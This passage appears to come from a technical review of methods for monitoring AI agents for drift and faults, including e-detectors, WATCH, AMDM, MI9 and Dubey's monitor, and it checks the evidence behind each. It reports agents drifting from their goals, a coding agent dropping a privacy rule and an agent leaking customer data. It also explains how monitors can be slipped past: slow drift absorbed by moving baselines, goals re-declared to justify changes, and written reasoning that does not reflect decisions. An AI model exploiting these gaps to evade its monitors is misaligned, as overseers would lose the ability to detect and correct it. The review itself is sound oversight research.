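This guarantee is much weaker than the one from Ville's inequality. A monitor with an average run length of 100 steps could raise a false alarm in 39% of normal 50-step runs, whereas a single bet with a limit of 100 would do so in at most 1%. Shin and colleagues note that a monitor can keep the stronger guarantee if the stakes of all its bets add up to no more than 1. The later bets then have to be tiny, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

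Their method does not require a known distribution, or even a stable one. As an example, they used the points difference in each game to detect an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no difference exceeds 80 points and that the team's average was at most −1 before the change. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. The same approach could work for agents, because latency also has an upper limit if the software cuts off slow calls.

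The monitor also does not have to guess the size of the change. The average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the monitor can bet on failure rates of 10%, 25% and 50% at the same time by averaging one e-detector for each.

### Conformal test martingales and WATCH

Another way to bet without knowing the distribution is to use ranks. Suppose a company has 99 reference readings, each scored for strangeness, and a new reading is stranger than all but two of them. Its conformal p-value is then drawn at random between 0.02 and 0.03. When a new reading comes from the same source as the reference readings, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

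A conformal test martingale bets against this. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets such as

factor = 1.5 − p

The average factor is 1 if all p-values are equally likely, and higher if small ones are too common. No factor exceeds 1.5, so the score cannot reach 100 before the 12th reading. After the four steps of the feedback run it would be at most about 5, so this monitor is better suited to a long stream of runs, with one reading per run.

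An ordinary conformal test martingale raises an alarm about any lasting change, including harmless ones. WATCH is designed to avoid these unnecessary alarms by giving more weight to reference cases that resemble the current ones. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the model may still work well, and WATCH adjusts the weights. Reweighting cannot correct for a new infection that makes children unusually ill, because the same patient data now indicate a different risk of sepsis.

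A second martingale, which monitors only the inputs, helps find the cause of an alarm. If both martingales react, the inputs have probably moved too far from the reference data. If only the main one reacts, the relationship between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

The researchers tested WATCH on tabular data and images, but not on agents. With a false-alarm chance of at most 1%, it took an average of 116 to 190 readings to detect harmful changes in three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for an older sequential test. Relaxing the guarantee to an average of 20,000 readings before a false alarm shortened the delay only to 102–156 readings.

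WATCH's guarantee assumes that the weights are correct, but in practice another model estimates them. This may be why Oda's version of WATCH raised false alarms on new data after calibration. It detected sharp changes quickly, after 34 to 51 readings, but missed three of five subtle ones.

The theory also assumes that a new reading may depend on which readings came before it, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues left this assumption out of earlier versions of the paper but have since added it. It is usually false for steps within an agent's run, since reading a confidential file and then sending an email is different from sending the email first.

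### When the guarantees hold

All of these guarantees hold only if normal operation stays as it was when the monitor was set up. For E-valuator, new successful runs must resemble the calibration runs. Xie doubts that such stability is realistic for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers, the documents the model searches change, and providers update their models. Raghav's threshold, for example, flagged far more new runs than intended.

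The verifier can also change, for instance when a provider updates the model behind an LLM judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses an e-process with some human labels to tell whether the judge or the system it evaluates has drifted.

The false-alarm rate is also an average over all normal runs. If an unusual category makes up a tenth of those runs, a monitor can raise false alarms on half of that category and still meet a 5% limit, as long as it raises none on the other runs.

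A monitor that watches one continuing stream has to restart after each alarm, and Oda points out that the guarantee covers only the period up to the next restart. To limit false alarms across all periods, the company has to divide the permitted rate among them, for example in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. With 5% in total, the first period gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, so the monitor becomes less sensitive after every alarm.

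E-valuator's tests measured whether agents gave correct answers. Sadhuka and colleagues mention early detection of unsafe runs only as a future use. A label based on task success would count the feedback run as normal, because it did its job even though it leaked customer data. A safety version would need runs labelled by whether they broke a rule, including enough violations to train the classifiers. If one run in 1,000 breaks a rule, a company would have to check about 50,000 ordinary runs to find 50 examples, or stage the violations itself.

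## Tests on simulated agent logs

A monitor with a guaranteed false-alarm rate may still miss faults or catch them late. The easiest way to measure how many it catches, and how soon, is to test it on simulated logs. A program generates the measurements that a working agent might produce, then changes some of them at a chosen step to imitate a fault. The researcher knows exactly when the fault begins and can repeat a rare fault as often as needed. Simulation is therefore good for testing a detector's mechanics, such as whether its limit gives the intended false-alarm rate or how long it takes to detect a shift of a given size.

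A simulation cannot show that real goal drift would change those measurements, because whoever writes the program decides which measurements respond to drift, how strongly and how suddenly. In the experiments by Saebo and colleagues, a coding agent that gave up its privacy rule merely wrote "False" where it should have written "True". A simulated agent that becomes slower, more expensive and more error-prone as it drifts is much easier to detect than that coding agent.

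### How AMDM works

Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM) combines moving baselines with the Mahalanobis distance. Shukla sorts about 15 measurements into five groups, called axes:

- capability and efficiency, such as latency and completed tasks
- robustness, such as how well the agent copes with noisy inputs or changing goals
- safety and ethics, such as toxic or biased output
- human-centred interaction, such as user satisfaction and trust
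- economic and environmental impact, such as cost and carbon footprint

At each step, the monitor does the following:

1. It converts each measurement to a z-score, using the average and standard deviation of the latest 80 readings.
2. It combines the z-scores on each axis into one axis score, S.
3. It updates a moving baseline for each axis, θ = 0.25 × S + 0.75 × old θ, and flags the axis if S is more than k standard deviations from θ.
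4. It computes the Mahalanobis distance of the five axis scores from their usual average, and flags a joint anomaly if D² exceeds 15.1.

The limit of 15.1 comes from the chi-square distribution. With five scores, about 1% of normal steps should exceed it. The joint test is meant to catch unusual combinations, such as a sudden gain in efficiency together with a drop in safety. The monitor shrinks the estimated covariances to keep the distance stable when there is little data. All this added less than 3% to the computation required for the simulated workflows.

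Two details needed to rebuild the monitor are missing. The first is the value of the per-axis multiplier k. The list of default settings uses k for the chi-square limit instead. The second is how to combine the z-scores on an axis. If the monitor simply averages them, a fault in one measurement becomes harder to detect. For example, if an axis has three independent measurements and one jumps by three standard deviations, the average z-score rises by 1, which is only 1.7 times its own standard deviation.

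### The simulated faults and the results

Shukla simulated teams of agents that modernised old software, checked data quality or drafted credit-risk memos. The simulation injected four types of fault: goal drift, where agents deviated from their specification; safety violations, which were hallucinations (made-up statements) or toxic replies; "trust shocks", which were negative user feedback; and sudden increases in tool use.

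This simulation's definition of a safety violation does not cover every broken safety rule. It also depends on another program having already scored each reply for toxicity or invented content. The leak in the feedback run involves neither, so it would not count as a safety violation.

Shukla repeated each experiment ten times and compared AMDM with static thresholds and with each of its two tests alone. The first two results columns cover goal drift and include standard errors for the delays. The last column covers all four faults together, with each method's limit adjusted to catch 95% of them.

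| Method | Average delay | False positives | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static thresholds | 12.3 ± 1.4 s | 4.5% | 18.6% |
| EWMA alone | 9.8 ± 1.1 s | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| Mahalanobis alone | 10.1 ± 1.3 s | 3.1% | 10.4% |
| AMDM | 5.6 ± 0.9 s | 0.9% | 7.5% |

For safety violations, the average delay was 4.2 seconds with AMDM and 11.7 seconds with static thresholds.

These improvements appear large. The 6.7-second difference between AMDM and static thresholds is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation across the ten repetitions. But Shukla does not say how many steps the simulated agents took per second, so the 5.6-second delay could be a few steps or several dozen.

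### Checking the figures against each other

The paper's text gives a smaller speed advantage than its table implies. In the text, the gain over static thresholds is 2.3 to 3.9 seconds "across anomaly types", but the table implies 12.3 − 5.6 = 6.7 seconds for goal drift, and the figures for safety violations imply 7.5 seconds. The gain over the EWMA alone is 1.6 to 3.3 seconds in the text, but 4.2 seconds when calculated from the table. The paper does not explain these differences.

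The goal-drift results also don't show how many faults AMDM caught with 0.9% false positives. The only detection rate for all faults is 95%, with 7.5% false positives. A stricter limit cannot catch more faults, so the rate at 0.9% must be 95% or lower. For gradual drift, Shukla reports 90% detection with 10% false positives, so AMDM may have missed an even larger share of those faults at the stricter limit. If the average delay covers only detected faults, as is usual, missed faults could make AMDM look faster than it is.

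Shukla does not define the false-positive rate, but it is probably the share of normal steps that are flagged, because three-sigma limits on 15 independent measurements would flag about 4% of them, close to the 4.5% for static thresholds. If so, a company whose agents take 4,000 steps a day would get about 36 false alarms a day at the 0.9% setting and 300 at the 7.5% setting. Real faults are usually rare, so most of the alarms could be false at either setting.

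AMDM's false-positive rate of 0.9% is also hard to reconcile with the rates of its two tests, 2.8% and 3.1%. If AMDM raises an alarm whenever either test does, its false-positive rate with the same settings would be between 3.1% and 5.9%.

Requiring both tests to agree could bring the rate down to 0.9%, but the alarm would have to wait for the slower test. If the tests caught every fault, the average delay would be at least 10.1 seconds. Counting only joint anomalies does not help either, because the joint test uses the axis scores directly, without the EWMA baselines, and so should perform exactly like the Mahalanobis test alone.

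The most likely remaining explanation is different settings. AMDM may have used stricter limits than the two tests did when they ran separately. Stricter limits normally delay alarms, as Shukla's sensitivity checks found, so they could explain AMDM's speed only if the two tests are fast on different faults. This is possible because a moving baseline and a joint distance respond to different patterns. But Shukla doesn't report the settings for the separate tests or the share of alarms that came from each part of AMDM.

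Some of AMDM's fivefold reduction in false positives over static thresholds could also come from a weak baseline. If the thresholds' 4.5% false-positive rate does come from three-sigma limits on 15 measurements, widening the limits to about 3.4 sigma would lower it to 0.9% without any new method. The thresholds would then detect anomalies even more slowly, so the weak baseline does not explain AMDM's speed.

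### Why slow drift could escape AMDM

Shukla writes that the EWMA part of AMDM "responds effectively to gradual drift". This is doubtful for slow drift, because a moving baseline adapts to it, and AMDM applies two moving baselines in sequence.

Suppose a measurement rises by a tenth of its normal standard deviation at every step. After 80 steps of drift, the average of the latest 80 readings trails the newest one by 39.5 steps, or 3.95 normal standard deviations. The rise also increases the standard deviation of those 80 readings to about 2.5 times its normal value. The z-score therefore levels off at 3.95/2.5, or about 1.6, however far the measurement climbs.

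The second baseline then catches up with that 1.6, so the axis test no longer detects any difference.

The joint test is unlikely to detect the drift either. If the axis contained only this measurement, a lasting score of 1.6 would add about 2.5 to D², which averages 5 in normal operation and must exceed 15.1 for the test to detect anything.

AMDM would do much better with a sudden jump. The simulated goal drift seems to have been closer to a jump, because even fixed limits detected it after 12 seconds on average. The measurements must have changed a lot quickly, unless the simulated agents took very many steps per second. The study is therefore weak evidence about drift that builds up over hundreds of steps or over weeks of separate runs.

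Shukla also calculated which axes contributed most to the joint anomaly score. Capability and robustness accounted for most of the score in goal drift, while safety and human-centred interaction dominated in safety violations. This breakdown would help an investigator if real faults behaved the same way, but in a simulation it mostly reflects which measurements the program changed for each fault.

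### The production log and the released code

The paper's title promises a "real-world evaluation", and Shukla did collect real data: 8,400 events over two weeks from an assistant for office workers. Two people labelled the anomalies independently and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

The paper reports no detection results for this log. It does not give the number of anomalies, how many AMDM found and how soon, or how many false alarms it raised. The introduction bases the improvement from 12.3 to 5.6 seconds on "simulations and real-world logs", but the abstract and experiments section base it on simulated goal drift alone.

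The paper's other real-world material is three company projects described by the consulting firm McKinsey. Shukla worked from a public summary and listed measurements it left out, such as fairness, user trust and energy use. There is no sign that Shukla ran AMDM on data from these projects. Shukla still writes that the monitor reveals goal drift and fairness violations that static thresholds miss in such cases.

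The released code does not fill these gaps. The paper links to a GitHub repository, *Adaptive Multi‑Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM)* by Manishms18, which lists a small sample file, a program that generates artificial data, and the monitor. The demonstration has four measurements on two axes instead of about 15 on five. The repository does not list the production log or any of the three scripts that, according to the paper's appendix, reproduce its figures. Researchers can test the algorithm on their own data, but they cannot check the published results with these files.

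A second toolkit, by the developer jlov7, is also called *Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM)*. It also combines an EWMA with a Mahalanobis distance, and adds separate detectors for goal drift, bursts of tool errors and jumps in cost or latency. It reads standard agent logs, including those in OpenTelemetry format, and comes with its own simulator and test program. The project's description gives no test results, so it does not replicate Shukla's results, and there appears to be no other replication. Shukla has since published the paper in a journal, but the figures above are from the preprint.

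### Comparing an agent only with itself on the same goal

AMDM uses one baseline for everything an agent does, while MI9, the framework by Wang and colleagues, compares behaviour only with the baseline for the agent's current goal. In one of their examples, an agent that watches for breaches of trading limits starts sending fewer alerts while its stated goal stays the same. The drift detector raises an alarm because a change of goal cannot explain the drop.

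An agent could exploit this by declaring a new goal to justify a change in behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that the monitor accept a new baseline only if the declared goal fits both the agent's behaviour and outside information. For a goal with no history, the monitor uses the baseline of a similar goal or starts with cautious limits.

The detector has one test for readings such as latency and another for the mix of actions. For latency, it uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks recent and baseline readings together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The test does not assume a bell curve, so it suits latencies better than a three-sigma limit does. For the mix of actions, the detector uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

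JS(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

Here P is the current share of each action, Q is the usual share, M is the average of the two, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Dividing the result by ln 2 gives a number between 0, for identical shares, and 1, for no overlap. For example, if an agent normally splits its calls equally between searching and writing, and now spends 70% of them on searching, this number is 0.03.

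A value that small can easily arise by chance. With eight kinds of action and a sample of 20 actions, the divergence from the baseline averages about 0.06 even when the agent's behavior has not changed. With 400 actions, the average falls to about 0.003. The test therefore works better on many runs pooled together than on a single short run.

Wang and colleagues tested the whole MI9 framework, but not this detector separately, on 1,033 scenarios written by the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the monitoring logs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% for a combination of OpenTelemetry and a rule engine.

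These figures are weak evidence about drift detection because goal drift was not one of the scenario categories. The scenarios included prompt injection, data poisoning and unauthorised access, and 362 of them contained no attack. The results also depend on what language models predicted MI9 would detect, because the models wrote both the events and the logs of each framework's responses.

The paper's false-positive rate, which it defines as a share of detections, is also suspiciously low at 0.0121%. One false alarm among eight detections in a single scenario, averaged over all 1,033 scenarios, would produce exactly that figure. Only one false alarm in more than a thousand varied scenarios would be remarkable. It seems more likely that the simulated logs contained little of the harmless but odd behaviour that sets off monitors in real deployments.

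### A limit for review and a higher limit for shutdown

An alarm can lead to a quick human check or to stopping the agent, and a mistaken shutdown is much worse than an unnecessary check. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a separate alarm threshold for each response. Its monitor is designed for financial institutions and reads the reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts. This is meant to catch changes that output statistics miss, such as when an agent still approves 73% of credit applications but for different reasons.

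The monitor converts each piece of reasoning to a list of numbers and computes two averages. One covers a fixed set of approved runs, which the authors call the "Golden Path", and the other covers the latest 100 runs. The drift score is

D = 1 − cosine similarity of the two averages

It is 0 if the averages point in the same direction. The approved set needs 500 runs for the riskiest agents and 50 for the least risky, and people have to check at least a tenth of the runs. Because this baseline stays fixed, slow drift cannot become part of it, as it can with AMDM's baseline.

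If D passes a limit δ, the system flags the agent, and a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. If D passes 1.5δ, or if nobody has resolved the first flag by a deadline of 2 to 14 days, the system suspends the agent and any agents that depend on its output. Most false alarms should therefore lead only to a review.

The most useful result is that an obvious method of setting δ makes it too low. The method is to split the 500 approved runs in half many times, compute D between the halves, and choose the value that only 5% of the splits exceed. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, this limit flagged about 90% of the healthy high-risk agents, because the monitor compares 500 runs with 100, not 250 with 250. Random variation in D is roughly proportional to the sum of 1/n for the two averages, which is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the halves but 1/500 + 1/100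 = 0.012 in use. Healthy agents' scores are therefore typically 50% higher than those between the halves, and nearly always exceed the limit.

For the least risky agents, which have only 50 approved runs, the same method instead sets the limit too high, because the averages of two halves of 25 runs differ more than the averages the monitor compares. As a result, one drifting agent received only a review flag. Drawing random samples of the same sizes as in real use fixes this. Simulation is well suited to finding this kind of error because the error does not depend on what real drift looks like.

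The drift detection test used 17 simulated agents, with random vectors in place of written reasoning. With the corrected limits, the monitor suspended all seven drifting agents and flagged none of the ten healthy ones. But the test was easy. The drifting agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times δ, while the healthy ones scored about 0.6 to 0.9 times δ. In the final results, no agent scored between δ and 1.5δ, so none triggered the review stage that distinguishes this design.

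The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence. The limits allow 1% to 10% of healthy agents to be flagged, depending on the agent's risk. If the limits worked exactly as intended, all ten healthy agents would pass about 55% of the time. The paper also does not report detection delays, which could be long because the average covers the latest 100 runs, and just after a sudden change most of those runs are old.

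Real written reasoning may also not reflect how the model reached its decision. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge this and treat a large shift as a reason for review, not as proof that the agent's hidden reasoning has changed. They also warn that real runs may vary more than the approved ones or depend on each other, either of which would make their limits too strict.

### Early warning in a finance simulation

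Some violations are visible only in the combined decisions of many agents. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) demonstrates this with 200 simulated credit agents at Santander's AI lab. Two groups of applicants were equally creditworthy, but one had short credit histories, which made its scores less certain. As the agents became steadily more averse to uncertainty, the difference in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no agent broke its own equal-treatment rule.

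In a second simulation, the researchers tested whether a monitor of the whole population could warn before a violation. At each step it sampled 400 decisions, sorted them into eight kinds of action and computed

M₂ = 1 − JS / ln 2

from their shares and the expected ones. M₂ is 1 when the shares are exactly as expected. The shift from 50% to 70% searching in the earlier example would lower it to 0.97.

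One of the eight actions was prohibited and normally made up about 1% of decisions. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 300 steps, half of them with drift. The drift had two phases. For the first 70 steps, only the shares of permitted actions changed. The prohibited action's share then began to rise towards 35%, and a violation occurred when it reached 10%.

The test compared the M₂ monitor with one that counted prohibited actions. Both used the same sample of decisions and an alarm limit that gave false alarms in at most 5% of the runs without drift. The M₂ monitor raised its alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the counting monitor. Both eventually separated the drifting runs from the others perfectly.

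Equal false-alarm limits make this a fairer comparison than AMDM's goal-drift results, but the outcome depends largely on how the drift was designed. The count has nothing to detect during the first 70 steps, whereas M₂ responds to any change in the shares. M₂'s 53-step lead is shorter than that first phase, and most of it would disappear if the phase lasted only ten steps. If the agents had moved straight to the prohibited action, the simple count would probably have been at least as fast, because it tracks only that action.

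de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues are open about this. They state that they deliberately built the drift in two stages, that their agents follow simple formulas instead of using language models, and that the size of the effect will not carry over to real systems. They also point out that M₂ misses any harm that leaves the monitored shares unchanged. For example, if agents start approving the wrong customers but approve as many as before, the shares of approvals and refusals stay the same.

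The 5% false-alarm rate does not cover changes in the mix of permitted actions, because the runs without drift contained none. M₂'s early warnings came from detecting such a change, which was harmless in itself but always came before a violation in this simulation. In a real bank, a new product or a busy season would also change the mix. If 20 changes of this size led to no violation for each one that did, and M₂ detected them all, only one in 21 of these early warnings would be correct.

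## Tests on live agents with faults injected

Researchers can also inject faults into an agent while it works, for example by making a tool return errors or by giving the agent the wrong documents. As in a simulation, they choose the fault and know when it starts. But here the agent's own reaction produces the telemetry, so they can check whether the fault changes the measurements at all. They can't learn from these tests how common the fault is in normal use, or whether agents' natural failures look similar. They also assume that the agent is not trying to avoid detection.

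The main study of this kind is Dubey's, which covers 2,823 runs across three frameworks for building agents. The runs used three small models on a local computer (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 3B) and one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents worked with mock tools or did short research tasks. All four models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

### How Dubey's monitor works

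The monitor learns from normal runs only. It works in five stages:

1. A neural network reads the telemetry of the steps so far and predicts the telemetry of the next step. Dubey uses several echo state networks, whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training only has to adjust the output layer.
2. After the step, the monitor compares the prediction with the actual readings. The difference is the "surprise", which it computes separately for each channel, meaning a group of related measurements such as those of the text or the type of action.
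3. A CUSUM in each channel adds up the surprise over time.
4. The monitor takes the channel with the highest sum and raises an alarm if that sum crosses a limit.
5. The limit comes from a separate set of normal runs, of which about 5% may exceed it.

These calculations take about 200 microseconds per step. Using the most abnormal channel keeps a fault in one measurement from getting lost among many normal ones, as can happen with the Mahalanobis distance. Predicting from earlier steps also lets the monitor take order into account. For example, a long email might be normal after the agent has read 20 messages but odd after it has read one.

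This design doesn't work against slow drift. The network predicts each reading from the latest ones, so its predictions follow a slow change, as a moving baseline would, and leave almost no deviation for the CUSUM to add up. Dubey found that no monitor based on per-step surprise detected slow goal drift. Only a measure of the run's self-consistency responded, and only weakly.

### Which faults the monitor caught

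Dubey's abstract gives a detection rate of 71% with a 5% false-alarm budget, and an AUROC of 0.872, and attributes both to the 2,823 runs. The same numbers appear later in the paper as the results of a simulation in which a program wrote the telemetry. Dubey warns there that no claim about deployment rests on the simulation. The results for each type of fault are a better guide to live agents:

| Injected fault | Share of faulty runs detected |
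|---|---|
| Looping (repeating the same action) | 48% to 100%, depending on the collection |
| Abrupt goal drift | 66% to 86% on four of five collections |
| Wrong documents | 0% to 20% |

Looping and sudden goal changes alter the agent's behavior, so they show up in telemetry. But an agent that receives the wrong documents may keep using the same tools at the same speed, so that fault may not show up.

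Dubey therefore added nine measurements of content, including a flag for whether a retrieved document shares words with the task. An extra alarm based on these raised detection of content faults from 27% to 58%, but the increase was only to 45% when the old and new measurements shared one false-alarm budget. The flag separated off-topic documents from relevant ones perfectly, which suggests that the injected documents were obviously wrong. In real work, a wrong document is more likely to be an outdated version of the right one, which word overlap would not reveal.

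Removing measurements of the model's uncertainty about its own words changed the detection rate by only 0.2 percentage points, so a company loses almost no detection ability if its provider withholds that information.

The main comparison was with a Mahalanobis distance, which has no memory of earlier steps. How much Dubey's monitor gained over it depended on how long the run continued after onset:

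| Steps left after onset | Lead in detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

This is expected from a CUSUM. In the feedback run, only one step follows the onset, so the company would gain little from the more complex monitor.

The two methods also catch partly different faults. In a pool of 1,002 faulty runs, which seems to include some simulated ones, Dubey's monitor caught 645 and the Mahalanobis distance caught 429, while both missed 300. Dubey also trained a combination of the two, which caught only about 600, fewer than the monitor alone. The combination was more reliable, though, because each method did badly on some collection of runs and the combination did not. Dubey recommends it when a company doesn't know how long its runs will continue after a fault.

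The same delay can be easier or harder to detect depending on where in the system it occurs. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications, with 25 runs for each type and another 25 without faults. Two of the types delayed a reply by about 15 seconds, one from a tool and the other from another agent. The tool delay made the step 15 seconds longer in the median case. With the agent delay, the change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower, because the other agent's working time already varies so much. A latency monitor would easily catch the slow tool but could miss the slow agent.

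The researchers then asked language models to name the fault from the record of the run. The best model was right in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 10% for guessing. The models hardly ever recognised a bypassed guardrail, in which a safety check lets through a request it should have blocked. The record then shows an ordinary "pass", and a model would need to know the policy to see that this is wrong. Some other faults became easier to name when the model could also see a normal run of the same task. For oversized responses, the share identified rose by up to 55 percentage points. This supports comparing an agent with reference data, at least for faults that change something measurable.

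### New reference data for each model

Reference data from one model can be useless for another. Dubey calibrated a monitor on the larger Qwen model and used it on Llama 3.1 with matching tasks. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of normal runs. Recalibrating on Llama's own normal runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the Qwen reference data had caused the poor detection.

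The monitor also performed near chance when moved to the smaller Qwen model. But even a recalibrated monitor reached only 0.556 on that model, so this test is weak evidence about transfer.

Dubey concludes that the reference data must come from the exact setup in use, with the same tools, typical delays and temperature (a setting for how random the model's choice of words is). A company that rents its model may need new normal runs every time the provider updates the model. Dubey's monitor needs at least 15 normal runs, far fewer than the 59 needed to be 95% sure that a 5% limit will hold.

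### Results on other groups' data

Dubey also tried the monitor on two collections of agent runs from other groups. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of these, AFTraj-2K. It contains 2,272 runs in which small teams of agents wrote code, solved maths problems or answered questions. About half of the runs failed. The researchers created about two thirds of these failures by inserting a mistake into a successful run. The other failures were natural, and a language model proposed and checked the step at which each run went wrong.

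Without retraining, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 on AFTraj-2K. But when its false-alarm rate was capped at 5%, it detected only 4.8% of the failures, no better than flagging 5% of runs at random. AUROC summarizes performance across all alarm thresholds, so it can be fairly good even when the monitor catches almost no failures at a strict one.

Part of the explanation is that the CUSUM has few steps left after onset, since the runs average 11.5 steps and errors in the coding runs tend to come in the second half. The kind of mistake probably matters too. In one coding run, all the tests passed, but the researchers rewrote the testing agent's next message to report a possible error in the code. Only the message's text was wrong, and telemetry barely reflects text.

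The other collection, *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), has 1,000 runs averaging nine turns, of which 497 are unsafe. A generator wrote the requests, tool calls and tool results, so no agent carried out the runs. It often produced a safe and an unsafe version of the same scenario, and people then checked the labels. In some unsafe runs, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later.

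Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 on these runs, which is surprisingly good given that language models have trouble classifying them. GPT-5.4, which read the full text, caught 87% of the unsafe runs, but its precision of 68.5% implies it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Perhaps the monitor did well because the generated unsafe runs differ from the safe ones in some simple way, such as length, which *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* found to explain much of the performance reported for other monitors. ATBench labels only whole runs, so it can't show whether an alarm came before the harm.

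### What an LLM judge adds

Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM judge on 161 prompts from the labelled runs, and it missed different faults. It recognised all 21 cases of goal drift, but only 18% of the cases in which corrupted content had reached the agent. Overall, it caught 55% of faults and raised false alarms on 5% of the normal cases.

To save money, a company might call the judge only when the monitor finds something odd. Dubey had earlier simulated this arrangement with an assumed judge that catches 90% of faults. It kept about 82% of the detections that a judge at every step would make, with 8% of the calls. That result did not hold with the measured judge. The arrangement still saved most of the calls but kept only 43% of the detections. A stronger judge would presumably do better, but each judge has to be measured.

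### Failures that nobody injected

The monitors did much worse on natural failures. Dubey ran 30 tasks at a high temperature without injecting faults, and 11 of them failed. In seven, the agent stopped before finishing the task and didn't report a problem. In three it made up a count, and in one it mixed retrieved material with unsourced claims.

The monitors caught only one of the three made-up counts. Their AUROC across all 11 failures was 0.31 to 0.42, so the monitors usually rated the failed runs as more normal than the successful ones. One likely reason is that an agent that stops early has fewer steps in which to do anything unusual. The monitors also raised false alarms on 36% of the successful runs, even with reference data collected at the same temperature.

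Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, so Dubey ran a second experiment to collect more, with the analysis fixed in advance. Its 55 runs produced only two possible fabrications. Dubey had required at least ten and so drew no conclusion. The first experiment is still a serious warning, because monitors are best at detecting faults that make an agent visibly busier or more erratic, and most of the natural failures in that experiment were omissions.

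### Checks that recompute the answer

For such failures, simple checks worked better than statistics. One check recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results it received. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. Dubey compared them with the monitor on the same runs:

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on good runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
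| Recomputed totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these same runs, so these results would overstate how well the checks work. On 120 new runs with the checks unchanged, recomputing totals caught 54% of failures and both checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms. Without recalibration, the checks also caught all 110 failures on Llama 3.1 and flagged none of the ten good runs.

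These checks are a kind of fixed rule and share its main limitation, that somebody has to know in advance what a correct run contains. That is easy for an invoice total. It is harder if the feedback agent reports that 40% of customers complained about delivery, because checking that figure requires first deciding which emails count as such complaints. The checks would also miss the leaked customer data, since the agent made every call the task required.

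Dubey also tested repair by returning 55 failed runs to an earlier step and letting the agent try again. A plain retry fixed 16% of the runs, while telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45% and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%.

### Monitors that learn from failures

Dubey's monitor uses normal runs only. Three other monitors from 2026 also use examples of failure, though in different ways.

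Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a network on 5,752 normal runs to compress each run into 128 numbers and reconstruct it. A run looks anomalous if it does not fit the task or if the network reconstructs it badly. Advani used faulty runs only to set the alarm threshold, and created them by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal runs, such as closing the music app between two searches for songs.

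On new runs altered in the same way, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) was 0.88 for one dataset and 0.94 for the other. The reported figures imply false alarms on roughly 9% and 4% of normal runs. Checking a run took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor. However, GPT-5 added the faults by editing records of finished runs, so no agent ever reacted to them. The edits also tend to make a run longer, so length might reveal which runs were altered. F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of 11 or more.

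Advani also reports catching 86% of the bad runs in a security benchmark and 92% of those in Who&When, a collection of failures by teams of agents. Neither test set included normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. False alarms are a concern because Dubey's monitor flagged 75% of normal runs when applied to an unfamiliar model.

AgentForesight, the monitor that Zhang and Zhu's team built with AFTraj-2K, needs much more detailed labels. It is a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1,940 runs in which each failure is marked with the step that caused it and the agent responsible. Part of the training shows the model the same run just before and just after the mistake, so it learns to change its verdict at that point. In use, after every step, the model reads the run so far and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm. Each check takes about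 one second on a high-end processor, about 5,000 times as long as Dubey's monitor takes per step.

In the test on 332 new runs, AgentForesight raised an alarm on 125 of the 163 failures (77%) and on 4 of the 169 good runs (2.4%). Of the 125 alarms on failures, 50 came at the step with the mistake, 44 came one step later, 28 came later than that, and 3 came before the mistake.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, located the mistake to within one step in 51% of the failures, about the same as AgentForesight's 50%. But it also flagged 43% of the good runs. AgentForesight's special training therefore mainly reduced false alarms, at least on the kinds of task it was trained on.

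The result on Who&When is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that AgentForesight named the right step in 57.7% of cases, against 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages match 15 of 26 runs and 16 of 42, and the other models' scores fit the same pattern, so the scores probably leave out runs in which the model raised no alarm. If so, AgentForesight found about as many mistakes as GPT-4.1 but raised fewer alarms at the wrong step.

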